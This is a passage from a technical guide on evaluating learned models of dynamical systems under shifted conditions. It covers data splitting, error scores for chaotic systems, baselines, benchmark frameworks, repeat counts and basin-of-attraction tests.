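The tester can also use the comparison of lists for planning, by listing the conditions of training and of intended use and then testing every item that differs. Level 0 is always worth running, because a failure at another level is hard to interpret if the model already fails on familiar trajectories.

One example is a model that helps anaesthetists choose doses of propofol, a drug that keeps patients unconscious during surgery. *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (Meir, Linial and colleagues, 2026) describes each case by a starting state (the drug's concentration in different tissues), the patient's parameters and a dose schedule. New patients have new parameters, so the model needs a level 3 test. A dose raises the concentration in the blood, so a schedule unlike those in the training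 data is a level 5 test. Unseen basins matter little here, because the drug leaves the body once the doses stop.

The effects of unfamiliar patients and unfamiliar doses are hard to separate because doctors fit the dose to the patient. Meir and colleagues draw the starting state, the parameters and the dosing schedule from one joint distribution, and shifting the patients' parameters also shifts the doses. If a model failed such a test, nobody could tell which of the two shifts caused the failure. A simulator can separate them by also running new patients on familiar schedules and familiar patients on new schedules.

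Meir and colleagues also assume that someone fixes the whole schedule in advance. When an anaesthetist adjusts the dose while watching the patient, the intervention depends on the patient's state. A model that recommends those adjustments needs a separate test, because its errors will influence the next dose and therefore the states it has to predict.

A weather emulator is a learned model that steps the atmosphere forward much faster than a conventional simulation. For ten-day forecasts, the physical laws stay the same, and the tests that matter are later years (level 0), horizons beyond those used in training (level 1) and storms or heatwaves more extreme than any in the record (level 2a). Observation conditions also matter, because the emulator may start from an estimate of today's weather made by a different agency from the one used in training.

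If a researcher uses the same emulator to simulate a climate with twice as much carbon dioxide, the gas's concentration is a changed parameter, so level 3 is essential. Using the emulator to predict what would happen if the surface of the Pacific stayed two degrees warmer requires level 5. Good ten-day forecasts are only weak evidence that the emulator will be accurate in either case.

### Stating the size of a shift

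Tests on "new parameters" vary widely in how far they move the parameters from their training values. Richter and Kilbertus multiplied all the pendulum's parameters by 1.2, but raised the infection rate in the epidemic model from 2 to between 8 and 12. At the least, a test report should give the training range and the test range for every quantity that changed. Dividing the distance between the two ranges by the spread of the training values makes shifts in different parameters easier to compare.

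Such distances can still mislead, because they do not measure how a change affects the system's behavior. If all four rates in the hare and lynx equations rise by 20%, every arrow in the vector field keeps its direction and grows by 20%, so the populations follow the same loop 20% faster. Raising only the lynx death rate by 20% moves the parameters less, but it shifts the balance point from 25 hares to 30 and changes the loop.

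Some parameters have no effect until something else changes. Meir and colleagues point out that a pendulum's mass does not influence its motion unless an outside torque acts on it. A test that makes the pendulum ten times heavier and lets it swing freely is therefore still a level 0 test. When a torque is applied, the same change in mass cuts the torque's effect to a tenth.

A very small parameter change can also alter the system's behavior qualitatively. In the equation for the ball, dy/dt = −y/2 + kx − x³/10, the training value of k is 1. Lowering k to 0.2 moves the two valleys closer together, from ±3.16 to ±1.41. Lowering k from 0.05 to −0.05, a change one eighth as large, merges them into one.

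For levels 3 to 5, the error of a frozen copy is a more informative measure of a shift's size. To get it, the tester runs the true equations from training, unchanged, from the test's starting states and scores the result as a forecast. This is the score a model would get if it had learned the training system perfectly but did not adapt to the shift. If the error is no larger than the measurement noise, the shift is too small to test anything. When all rates in the hare and lynx system are raised by 20%, the frozen copy follows the correct loop but is half a cycle behind after two and a half of its own cycles. The size of a shift therefore depends on the forecast horizon, and a report should give both.

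The epidemic example has a similar complication. In the standard model, early infections grow at the infection rate minus the recovery rate. With the values Richter and Kilbertus used, this difference rises from 1 in training to between about 7 and 11 in the test. The same ten time units then extend to a much later stage of the epidemic, so the parameter shift also lengthens the effective horizon.

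At level 2 the equations stay the same, so the frozen copy makes no error and its error cannot be used to measure the shift. The tester can instead report how far each starting state is from the nearest training state, and whether it is in a new basin of attraction. But distance is a poor guide to difficulty, as the two-variable example showed.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, tested much larger models on partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary in space as well as time. They combined each of five levels of complexity in the starting field with each of five settings of what they call dynamic scale. They changed the dynamic scale by keeping every frame of a simulation or skipping some, which changed the sampling interval but not the equations. By the definitions above, dynamic scale is an observation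 condition, although its name suggests a change in the physics.

The models were trained on three of the 25 combinations. On the wave equation, error rose to about nine times its level on those three when the interval was longer or shorter than the training range. On some other equations, leaving the training conditions made little difference or reduced the error.

Errors can also increase within the training range. When Chu and colleagues tested intervals and starting fields that had each appeared in training, but never together, the error averaged 2.57 times its level under familiar conditions. Starting fields outside the training range gave almost the same figure, 2.55. A few very bad cases raise both averages, but the results still show that a test can be new because of its combination of values, even if each value is familiar.

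### Crossing the levels with noise and sampling

Suppose a tester chooses five levels (0, 2a, 2b, 3 and 5), three noise settings, three measurement schedules and five random seeds. Testing every combination takes 5 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 225 evaluations for each method. Level 1 needs no extra runs, because the tester can extend the same rollouts past the training horizon and score the later part separately.

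The amount of computation depends mostly on how many models must be trained. If the noise and the schedule also apply to the training data, each combination needs its own model for each seed, which makes 45 models, each evaluated at five levels. If they apply only to the context at test time, five trained models are enough. Each further factor multiplies the total. Chu and colleagues crossed five architectures, four variants of each, eight equations, three training mixtures, 25 test conditions and five horizons, which gave 60,000 measurements.

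Changing one factor at a time takes a fifth as many evaluations as the full design, but the tester cannot detect interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another. The tester would start from level 0 with clean, regular data, then separately try the four other levels, the two other noise settings and the two other schedules. Including the starting point, that makes nine conditions and 45 evaluations.

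Richter and Kilbertus's results show how that could lead to the wrong choice. On the pendulum with clean data, OrthoReg was far better than the other two methods under new parameters. Its advantage shrank quickly as they added measurement noise to the training data, and at high noise all three methods performed about equally. A tester who tried new parameters only with clean data would expect an advantage that disappears in noisy use. Richter and Kilbertus note that part of the cause may be the training targets, which were rates of change estimated from the noisy values.

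You can calculate the interaction between two shifts from four conditions. Aliee and colleagues crossed noise with missing observations and measured the share of possible links that their method classified correctly. For systems of ten variables, dropping a fifth of the observations raised this share from 97% to 98% without noise but lowered it from 78% to 71% with noise. The interaction is the difference between these two changes, −7 − 1 = −8 percentage points. With noise and 70% of the observations missing, the share fell to 50%.

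For systems of 50 variables, the same calculation gives +8 points, because dropping a fifth of the data lowered the score without noise and raised it slightly with noise. These equal and opposite results could easily be chance, so the design needs several seeds, each with newly simulated data and a new random start for training. An interaction is worth interpreting only if it is clearly larger than its variation between seeds.

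A smaller design tests only no noise and the highest noise, each with the best and the worst sampling schedule. With five levels and five seeds, these four combinations take 100 evaluations and at most 20 trained models. They still show whether noise makes poor sampling more harmful, and whether either factor does more damage at a particular level. Adding medium noise with the medium schedule brings the total to 125 evaluations and helps detect a sudden collapse between the extremes, though it cannot show which factor caused the collapse or exactly where it began.

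Combined shifts need not do more harm than separate ones. With balanced training data, Chu and colleagues found an average relative error of about 0.26 when both the interval and the starting field were in range. The error was 0.43 with only the interval out of range, 0.29 with only the starting field out of range, and 0.42 with both out of range. Adding the two separate increases would predict about 0.45 for the combined shift.

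Models can also keep the same ranking under every condition tested. *Foundation Inference Models for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) compares two pretrained models that infer equations from data, FIM-ODE and ODEFormer, on 61 systems under several combinations of noise and thinned-out observations. FIM-ODE reconstructed the trajectories better in every combination. If the ranking is the same at every corner of a design, the tester can reasonably leave out the intermediate settings. If the ranking changes between two corners, the tester should use the remaining evaluations on the settings between them, especially those closest to the intended use.

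## Splitting the data, choosing scores and comparing fairly

Even well-chosen test conditions give a misleading result if part of the test data was used to develop the model, or if the score doesn't measure the error that matters.

### Splitting by trajectory and environment

The tester should hold out the same unit that will be new when someone uses the model. That means a whole trajectory for a new starting state, and a whole environment (every trajectory recorded under one parameter setting) for changed parameters. Single time points are never suitable, since the model can interpolate them. Overlapping windows can also leak test data into the training set, though less visibly. Training code often cuts a trajectory into short windows, and two 100-step windows that start one step apart share 99 steps. The tester therefore has to split the data before cutting windows or computing anything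 else from the data, such as the means used for rescaling.

If there is only one long recording, the tester can hold out its last part and leave a gap before it. In a chaotic system, correlations decay exponentially with the time between samples, so samples far enough apart are nearly independent (Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy, 2024, *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*). In a periodic system, correlations never decay, so the held-out part repeats the same cycle and tests only a longer horizon.

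Adaptation tests need a further division, because the model is refitted on some data from the new condition. Nzoyem, Barton and Deakin (2024), in *Neural Context Flows for Meta-Learning of Dynamical Systems*, propose a four-part split for their shared collection of datasets, Gen-Dynamics:

| | Training environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| Data for fitting | train | ood_train |
| Data for scoring | test | ood_test |

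In their pendulum experiment, Nzoyem and colleagues train the model on 25 strengths of gravity between 2 and 24, with four trajectories for each. The model then adapts to two new strengths, 10.25 and 14.75, using one trajectory from each, and is scored on separate trajectories. Otherwise, it could score well by memorising the trajectories it adapted to. They report that one competing method tended to overfit such small samples.

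The "ood" in these names stands for out-of-distribution, but it means only that the environment is new. Both new strengths of gravity lie inside the training range. Starting states come from the same distribution in all four parts, so a level 3 test does not also test level 2.

### Choosing settings without the shifted test set

Every method has settings that training does not fit, such as the size of a network or the threshold in SINDy. Trying several settings on the shifted test set and reporting the best makes the result look better than it is. If 20 settings are equally good and their measured scores differ only by random error, the best score will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations better than the true one.

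Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, examine this problem for image classifiers trained on several environments and tested on a new one. They compare three ways to choose settings. The simplest is to hold out some data from each training environment and pick the settings that do best on it. This assumes that the new environment resembles the training environments, which was not true in Richter and Kilbertus's epidemic example.

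Another way to choose settings is to leave out one training environment at a time, score the model on the missing one, and average the scores. The tester then retrains on all the environments with the settings that scored best. This method assumes that the new environment is drawn from the same distribution as the training ones. With pendulums at five levels of friction, three of the five rounds test a value between the others and only two test a value beyond them, so the average mostly measures interpolation. If the model will face higher friction than any in training, the round that leaves out the highest value is the closest to that test.

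The last option is to select models using data from the test environment itself, known as oracle selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark. Researchers who report such results anyway should label them and limit access to the test data. In their own study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 queries of the test environment per algorithm, one for each choice of settings, and did not use that environment to decide when to stop training. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) estimates how much test information leaks through oracle selection by comparing its test accuracy with that of ordinary selection. Adding more test environments reduced the leak, since it is harder to tune a model to several at once. This evidence comes from classification, so the size of the leak may differ for dynamical models, but the mechanism is the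 same.

### Errors over short horizons

The basic score is the normalised error,

e = ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖

where x is the recorded trajectory, x̂ is the forecast, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all times and variables. A perfect forecast gives 0 and a forecast of zero everywhere gives 1. The score depends on where zero lies, though. In the Lorenz-63 system one variable, z, is always well above zero on the attractor, so forecasting every variable's average already gives an error of about 0.48. Dividing by ‖x − x̄‖ instead, where x̄ is the average, makes that forecast score 1. Each variable should first be divided by its standard deviation, or hares will count for more than lynx merely because there are more of them. The same standard deviations should apply in every condition. Otherwise, a shift that doubles the size of the fluctuations will halve the score for the same absolute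 error.

Percentage errors divide by the true value at each time, so they become very large when that value is near zero. For the ball between two valleys, this would happen whenever the ball crossed the hump at x = 0. Nzoyem and colleagues had to drop values below 0.001 on one of their systems before computing percentage errors.

For chaotic systems, the valid prediction time is easier to interpret. It is the first time at which the error passes a threshold ε, usually expressed in Lyapunov times:

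valid prediction time = λ × (first t at which e(t) > ε)

Here e(t) is the distance between forecast and truth at time t, divided by the system's typical distance from its average, and λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. The threshold ε is a convention, so reports must state it. A perfect model that starts with a relative error of δ lasts about ln(ε/δ) Lyapunov times. With δ = 0.001, this is 6.0 for ε = 0.4 and 5.3 for ε = 0.2. Some regions of an attractor are much easier to forecast from than others, so the score should be an average over many starting states.

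### Why squared error fails on chaotic systems

Once forecasts are no longer correlated with the true trajectory, squared error ranks some bad models above a perfect one. Suppose a variable has variance σ² on the attractor. At long horizons, a perfect model's forecast and the true value behave like two independent draws from the same distribution, so their expected squared difference is 2σ². A constant forecast at the mean has an expected squared error of only σ², half that of the perfect model, despite having no dynamics. Minimising squared error at long horizons therefore pushes models towards flat forecasts.

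Göring and colleagues also object to testing reconstruction with squared error because it does not measure long-run properties, such as the shape of an attractor, and isn't guaranteed to reveal that a model has missed one of several attractors. They propose two scores without these limitations and prove that both grow with the size of the missed attractor's basin.

### Scores for long-run behavior

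The first of these, the statistical error, compares how much time the model and the system spend in each region. For a single variable, the Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions is

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(q) − G⁻¹(q)| dq

where F⁻¹(q) and G⁻¹(q) are the values below which a fraction q of each distribution lies. With two samples of equal size, the tester sorts both and averages the differences between values of the same rank. For several variables, the sliced version projects both trajectories onto a random direction, computes W₁ there, and averages over many directions. Göring and colleagues use 1,000 directions, and then average the result over a grid of starting states.

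If the ball's true resting point is x = 3.16, the sliced distance is about 4.0 for a model that predicts −3.16 and about 0.1 for a model that predicts 3.00. Comparing histograms with narrow bins would score the two errors the same, because neither prediction falls in the same bin as the true value.

The topological error is the share of starting states for which the model's long-run behavior fails at least one of three conditions. All its Lyapunov exponents (a system has one for each variable) must have the same signs as the true ones. The largest must be within 25% of its true value. The sets on which the model's trajectory and the true one settle must also be close in Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between any point of one set and the nearest point of the other. For the ball, Göring and colleagues allow a gap of 0.4. At the bottom of either valley, both true exponents are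 −0.25, which is minus half the friction coefficient. A model with twice the true friction would let the ball rest in the right places but still fail the second condition.

To compute the exponents, they discard the first part of each trajectory, multiply the matrices that describe how small displacements change at each step, and measure how fast the product stretches or shrinks them. For stable cycles, the conditions need an absolute tolerance because the largest exponent is exactly zero, so a percentage error is undefined and a tiny numerical error can flip the sign.

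Neither score depends directly on speed, which the power spectrum captures. The spectrum gives the strength of the variation at each frequency, and the error compares logarithms:

P = ln |FFT(x)|², error = ‖P̂ − P‖ / ‖P‖

The fast Fourier transform (FFT) splits a series into waves of different frequencies. For data that vary in space, the tester can apply it across space instead of time. When all four hare and lynx rates rise by 20%, the share of time spent at each point of the loop stays the same, so the sliced distance is zero. But every peak in the spectrum moves to a frequency 20% higher.

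The table applies the scores to four long forecasts of the Lorenz-63 system, each with a known fault.

| Forecast | Squared error | Sliced Wasserstein distance | Power-spectrum error | Topological error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations, slightly wrong start | 2σ² | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0 |
| True equations, run 20% too fast | 2σ² | Near 0 | Clearly above 0 | 0 |
| Long training recording, replayed in a loop | 2σ² | Near 0 | Near 0 | 1 |
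| Constant at the average | σ² | Large | Large | 1 |

Running the system 20% too fast raises the largest exponent by 20%, which is within the 25% tolerance. The replay has no positive exponent, because two copies of a recording that start close together don't separate.

All three long-run scores can also miss the same serious error. A model that ran the hare and lynx loop backwards, with the lynx increasing before the hares, would still match the loop, the share of time spent at each point, the spectrum for each species and the exponents. A forecast of a few months would reveal the error. Long-run scores can therefore supplement short forecasts but not replace them.

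### Small errors with the wrong long-run statistics

Park and colleagues show that a trained model can predict single steps accurately but fail over long runs. They fitted neural ODEs to 10,000 pairs of successive Lorenz-63 states, 0.01 time units apart, by minimising the squared one-step error. On 8,000 test points, the best plain network had an average relative error below 5%. But when they ran it forward for 50,000 steps, its orbit was unlike almost any orbit of the true system.

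They then trained the same kinds of network with an extra term in the loss:

loss = ‖F̂(x) − F(x)‖² + c ‖DF̂(x) − DF(x)‖²

F is the true one-step map, F̂ is the learned one, and c is a weight. DF is the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in each current variable affects each variable at the next step. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the long-run distributions and the combined error in the three Lyapunov exponents.

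| Network | Loss | Wasserstein distance | Exponent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Squared error | 18.97 | 9.70 |
| Plain | With Jacobian | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Residual | Squared error | 1.36 | 10.85 |
| Residual | With Jacobian | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Fourier | Squared error | 10.54 | 22.16 |
| Fourier | With Jacobian | 1.31 | 0.05 |

The x variable of the Lorenz system ranges over about 40 units, so a distance of 19 is nearly half the width of the attractor. The residual network trained on squared error and the Fourier network trained with the Jacobian have almost the same distance, but their exponent errors differ by a factor of about 200. A tester who compared only distributions would have rated the two networks equally good.

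The networks trained on squared error got the positive exponent, about 0.9, roughly right. Most of their error was in the negative exponent, about −14.5, which describes how fast the system returns to its attractor after a small push. Adding states off the attractor to the training data did not fix the statistics, which suggests that a lack of such states was not the only problem.

Park and colleagues explain the improvement with a theorem. For an idealised class of chaotic systems, if the errors in both the map and its Jacobian stay small along the model's own orbit, some true orbit stays close to the model's orbit throughout. That true orbit may be unusual, so they have to assume it is typical. On a variant of the tent map (a simple one-variable chaotic system) built to violate this assumption, training with the Jacobian gave small errors but the wrong statistics and exponents.

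Jacobian training is not a general remedy either. A simulator can supply the true Jacobian, but a recording doesn't contain it, and estimating it takes a lot of computation when there are many variables. In testing, a small one-step error is weak evidence that a long rollout will be accurate.

A model can also match a system's long-run distribution but get its dynamics wrong. Park and colleagues also trained a latent stochastic differential equation, which generates trajectories from a hidden random process. It matched the Lorenz distribution well but learned random disturbances that the true system lacks, and its negative exponent was about −11.8.

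### Baselines

A score of 0.3 is hard to interpret without the scores of simpler methods on the same data. The simplest method always forecasts the training average, and any model should beat it within the model's valid prediction time. Persistence, which repeats the last observed value, is harder to beat when measurements are frequent. For a system with a regular cycle, repeating the last full cycle is even harder to beat, and comparing against it helps reveal models that only copy their context.

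Comparing a large network with a library-based model such as SINDy shows whether the network improves on a short equation. Both should get the same data and the same effort in choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz show how much equal treatment can matter. When they gave ordinary training on pooled data the same 20-setting search as the methods designed for new environments, it beat the best earlier results on four image benchmarks by 0.8 to 2 percentage points. On two of those benchmarks, most earlier researchers had used a smaller network, so some of the gain may come from network size. Fair comparisons should equalise such choices too.

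The most informative baseline is a rollout of the true equations from the same imperfect inputs, because it shows how much of the error no model could avoid. For example, if measurement noise on Lorenz-63 is 1% of the state's typical distance from its average, and a forecast fails when its error reaches 40% of that distance, the error can grow 40-fold before the forecast fails. The largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9, so a forecast from one noisy measurement using the true equations lasts about ln(40)/0.9 = 4.1 time units. A learned model whose forecast from that measurement lasts 4 units has almost no room to improve, while one that lasts 2 could about double its forecast time.

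The learned model and the true equations must receive exactly the same inputs. If the model receives 100 noisy measurements as context, it can average out some of the noise, and may beat true equations that start from the last measurement alone. For a fair comparison, the tester should fit the starting state of the true equations to all 100 measurements. If random disturbances enter the system, the tester should run the equations many times, with new disturbances each time, and compare distributions or average forecasts.

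This baseline differs from the frozen copy, which keeps the training equations when the system changes. At level 3 the two mark the ends of a useful scale:

skill = (e_frozen − e_model) / (e_frozen − e_true)

If the frozen copy has an error of 0.50, the true new equations 0.10 and the model 0.20, the skill is 0.75, meaning the model has removed three quarters of the avoidable error. Outside simulations, the true equations are unknown, so the best available mechanistic model has to take their place.

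### The Common Task Framework

Researchers usually choose their own data splits and tune and score their own models, so they can make choices that favour those models. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, show this with a small network fitted to a noisy curve, the sum of a cosine and a straight line. They trained it 1,000 times on values of x between 20 and 40, changing only the random initial weights, and tested it between 0 and 50. The fit to the training data hardly varied, but the test error ranged from about 29 to 185 and averaged about 67. Someone who retrained the network until it did well could therefore report less than half the average error.

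The Common Task Framework therefore keeps the test data hidden. Participants receive training data, submit forecasts, and an independent referee scores them and posts the results. The initial benchmark uses two chaotic systems, Lorenz-63 and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a partial differential equation in one dimension of space. Each has twelve scores, listed here in the order of the framework's numbering:

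| Scores | Training data | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Long, clean recording | Short forecast; long-run statistics |
| 3, 4 | Medium noise | Remove the noise; long-run statistics |
| 5, 6 | High noise | Remove the noise; long-run statistics |
| 7, 8 | Few clean measurements | Short forecast; long-run statistics |
| 9, 10 | Few noisy measurements | Short forecast; long-run statistics |
| 11, 12 | Three parameter values | Short forecast at a value between them; at a value beyond them |

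For the last two scores, the model also receives a short stretch of data from the new parameter value. Every score is 100 × (1 − error), cut off at −100, and a method that can't produce a forecast receives −100. The short-forecast and noise-removal scores use the normalised error. The long-run score uses the power spectrum for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. For Lorenz-63, it compares 41-bin histograms of each variable over the final stretch of the forecast, sums the absolute differences and divides by the total count. A Lorenz-63 long-run score of 100 means the histograms are identical, 0 means half of their area overlaps, and −100 means they don't overlap.

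The next table gives some of the Lorenz-63 results, with the standard deviation where it was above zero. The LSTM is a recurrent network with trained gates that control how long it keeps information.

| Test | LSTM | Reservoir computer | SINDy | Constant average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short forecast, clean data | 99.34 ± 0.18 | 99.91 ± 0.06 | 81.83 | 51.71 |
| Long-run statistics, clean data | 52.37 ± 12.34 | 56.72 ± 10.00 | 36.00 | −91.20 |
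| Long-run statistics, medium noise | 50.75 ± 28.41 | −33.49 ± 70.39 | −96.80 | −91.87 |
| Removing high noise | 96.44 ± 0.10 | 95.07 ± 0.02 | −29.22 | 56.50 |
| Long-run statistics, high noise | 72.13 ± 3.54 | 18.99 ± 47.02 | −18.27 | −91.33 |
| Short forecast, parameter beyond training range | 60.11 | 99.97 | 15.07 | 60.88 |

Of these methods, the reservoir computer had the best short forecast on clean data, and its score hardly varied. After training on medium noise, its long-run score averaged −33, which means its histograms overlapped the true ones by only about a third on average. The spread was 70, so individual results must have differed enormously, and the average doesn't describe a typical outcome. The average was higher after high noise than after medium noise, but the spreads of 47 and 70 are too large to conclude that more noise helps.

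For a parameter beyond the training range, the LSTM scored 60, slightly below the constant average's 61. A neural ODE scored 43 on the clean short forecast, which is also worse than the constant average. Short and long-run scores can rank methods in opposite orders. PyKoopman, which fits a linear model to transformed variables, scored 34.50 on that forecast but 89.87 on long-run statistics, well above the reservoir computer. The histograms treat each variable separately and don't capture the order of events, so this result doesn't establish that PyKoopman reconstructed the attractor.

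On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, only five methods averaged higher over the twelve scores than a forecast of zero everywhere. The reservoir computer came first with 18.88. On Lorenz-63, the LSTM came first with 64.54, followed by DeepONet, a network that learns maps between functions, with 57.80 and the reservoir computer with 54.87. If the twelve scores vary independently, their spreads imply a standard deviation of at least 7 points for the reservoir computer's overall average, so its 3-point gap to DeepONet is too small to rank the two. Each method could also use a separately trained model for each task, so a high average doesn't mean that one model can perform all the tasks.

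The framework has gaps as a test of these methods. Its datasets are deliberately small, which puts large networks at a disadvantage. Its only baselines are the two constant forecasts. Without a baseline that uses the true equations, readers can't tell how far a long-run score of 57 is from the best attainable score, which must be below 100 because two finite stretches of the same attractor have slightly different histograms. The standard settings of Lorenz-63 are public, so a participant could simulate much of the hidden future. The sea-surface temperatures planned for the framework's first competition avoid that weakness. A leaderboard that allows many submissions would again let people tune to the test set, so a cap like Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 20 queries is useful here too.

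### Repeats and intervals

Which repeats a test needs, and how many, depends on the claim. An engineer who wants to know whether one finished model is safe to use under stated conditions must run it on many independent trajectories, but doesn't need to retrain it. Showing that a method works requires repeating the training with new random initial weights and preferably new training data. Showing that a model works at new parameter values requires testing many such values, because a thousand trajectories at two strengths of gravity still sample only two values.

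The framework's spreads cover only part of this variation. The constant forecasts have spreads of zero on Lorenz-63, as SINDy does on every score in the table above, because methods with no random element always give the same answer on the same data. Data from a different stretch of the Lorenz system would change their scores. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz went further by repeating their entire study three times, with new data splits, new initial weights and a new search for settings each time. This required training 45,900 networks, but it showed how much a method's score depended on a lucky search.

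With n independent repeats, an average m and a standard deviation s, the 95% interval for the true average is

m ± t × s/√n

where t is 2.8 for five repeats and approaches 2 for many. If five runs had produced the reservoir computer's −33.49 ± 70.39, the interval would reach from about −121 to 54, which covers more than three quarters of the scale. Narrowing it to ±10 would take about 200 runs. For the clean short forecast, five runs would be plenty. The tester can estimate s from a small pilot and fix the number of repeats before the main test, because stopping as soon as the result looks good biases it.

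Testers should compare two methods on the same test trajectories and compute a confidence interval for the difference between their scores. Much of the variation in scores arises because some trajectories are harder than others, and this variation cancels in the difference. Time steps within a trajectory are not independent repeats, so testers who compute the interval by resampling the data should resample whole trajectories or environments.

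An average can also hide a split between runs that work and runs that fail. Göring and colleagues trained each model 50 times and plotted the full distribution of errors, which makes such a split visible. The share of failed runs also needs a confidence interval. If none of 20 retrained models diverges, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Dropping runs that diverge makes an unstable method look reliable. Cutting scores off at −100, as the framework does, gives a forecast just past the cutoff the same score as one that diverges to infinity. Reporting the median over all runs, together with the number that diverged, avoids both problems.

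## Testing longer horizons, new starting states and unseen basins

Levels 1 and 2 leave the system's equations unchanged, so the tester needs only longer trajectories for level 1 and trajectories from other starting states for level 2. Both tests can still take the model into states that its training data doesn't cover.

### Continuing past the training window

For level 1, the tester cuts off the training data at time T, runs the model from the same starting states to a much later time, and plots the error against time. Averaging the error over the whole run can mislead, because a ball at rest in its valley is easy to forecast. A model that gets the descent wrong but the resting place right will score better the longer the run continues.

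The test measures different things depending on where the system goes after T. On a cycle or a chaotic attractor, later states resemble earlier ones, so a longer run mainly shows whether small errors build up. If the system has not yet settled, a longer run also tests the model on states that the training data do not contain.

An epidemic is a good example. Su, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, simulated one with the standard SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R) fractions:

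dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

A neural ODE was trained on all three fractions over the first fifth of the epidemic, with its outputs constrained to be non-negative and add up to 1. It fitted this window almost exactly but failed on the remaining four fifths. A variant that first compressed the series into a hidden state failed in the same way.

A possible reason is that nearly everyone is susceptible early in an epidemic, so βSI is almost equal to βI. If β is 0.5 per day and γ is 0.25 per day, infections grow at a rate of 0.25 per day at first, and at 0.245 once 1% of the population has caught the disease. They stop growing only when S has fallen to 0.5. A recording that ends early therefore contains very little evidence that growth depends on S, and a network that computes growth from I alone will fit it about as well as one that also uses S. Such a network would predict the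 peak at the right time only by chance.

Su and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty for violating the SIR equations, leaving only the rates to be estimated. These networks forecast accurately, even when given only infection data. But when recovered people gradually lost their immunity, infection data alone were no longer enough for accurate forecasts, even though the penalty used the correct equations for that case too.

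In a separate benchmark that gave every method only infection data, the neural ODE had a root-mean-square error of 0.098 on an SIR epidemic, compared with 0.096 for ARIMA, a standard statistical forecaster. Su and colleagues' hybrid, which has epidemic equations built in, had an error of 0.022. They left the competing methods at their default settings, so tuning them might narrow the gap.

To find out why a long forecast fails, the tester can restart the model from the true state at several times after T and make a short forecast from each. If the short forecasts are accurate, the long one failed because small errors accumulated. If they are poor, the model has the wrong vector field at the new states, and a more stable rollout will not fix it.

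### Mapping the error over starting states

For level 2, the tester varies the starting state systematically:

1. Choose a region of states that covers the intended use and extends beyond the training range, and place a grid over it. With two variables, 50 × 50 starts are affordable. With four, the same spacing would take 6.25 million, so the tester should sample at random or take a slice, such as all states in which a pendulum starts at rest.
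2. Run the true system from every start until it settles, and label the start with the attractor it reaches.
3. Run the model from the same starts and label its runs by the same rule. Two more labels are necessary, one for runs that settle where the system has no attractor and one for runs that diverge.
4. Colour the grid by whether the labels agree, and draw a second map of the error itself.
5. Average the scores separately for starts within the training range, starts in the training basin but outside that range, and starts in unseen basins.

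Norton and colleagues assign a run to the nearest resting point if its final energy is too low to cross the hump. If the velocity is unknown, they require the last 25 points to lie close to the resting point. Labelling a run by the side of the hump it starts on can give the wrong label. With the equations given earlier for the ball in two valleys, a ball released from rest at x = 5 stops in the right valley, but one released from x = 6 rolls through that valley, crosses the hump and stops on the left.

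The pattern of errors helps to identify the fault:

| Pattern on the map | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Errors only in a thin band along the basin boundary | The vector field is nearly right, and small errors tip the close cases |
| Every run from the unseen basin ends at the training attractor | The model has only one attractor |
| Runs settle where the system has no attractor | The model has a spurious attractor |
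| Errors grow with distance from the training starts, in every basin | The training range is too narrow |
| Runs diverge | The model's forces point outwards far from the data |

If the test starting states form a symmetric grid over two basins, a model that always predicts the training attractor is right for half of them, so 50% accuracy shows no skill. Near the basin boundary, a small error in the measured starting state can lead even the true equations to the wrong attractor. Running the true equations from starting states with the same measurement noise shows how wide a band of errors to expect around the boundary.

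### A good fit in one valley

A simple force shows how a model can fit one valley and fail in the other. Let the force on a ball be x − x³, which is the earlier two-valley force on a different scale. The ball can rest at x = 1 or x = −1, and the top of the hump is at x = 0. Suppose that all the data come from close to x = 1. The slope of the force there is −2, so the best straight line is −2(x − 1). Adding a squared and then a cubed term improves the fit:

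| Highest power in the fit | Force at x = 1.1 | Force at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.200 | 4 |
| 2 | −0.230 | −8 |
| 3 | −0.231 | 0 |
| True force | −0.231 | 0 |

Only the cubic model is correct in both valleys. The straight line predicts a force of 4 to the right at x = −1, where the ball should rest. This model has only one resting point, so every run ends in the training valley. Adding the squared term reduces the error at x = 1.1 about thirtyfold but worsens predictions in the other valley, because a ball released from rest anywhere left of x = 1/3 now runs away to the left without limit.

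The cubed term contributes 0.001 to the force at x = 1.1, but 8 at x = −1. If the data stay within 0.1 of the resting point, an error of 0.001 in the measured force is enough to hide the term that creates the second valley.

### When one basin determines the others

Göring and colleagues ask when data from some basins are enough to determine the rest. They call a learning problem (a class of models and a dataset) strictly learnable if every model in the class with zero statistical and topological error on the training basins also has zero error of both kinds on the unseen ones.

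For library-based models, they prove that a single trajectory can be enough if the library contains the right terms. As with the predator–prey loop, the trajectory determines the equation unless some weighted sum of library functions, with weights not all zero, equals zero at every recorded state. Each library function has the same form everywhere, so an equation determined in the left valley also holds in the right one.

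Göring and colleagues illustrate the exception with a system that has two cycles, one of which is a circle. SINDy recovered the full vector field from a trajectory at the other cycle, but not from one at the circle. Because x² + y² − 1 is zero everywhere on the circle, the regression can add any multiple of it without changing the fit.

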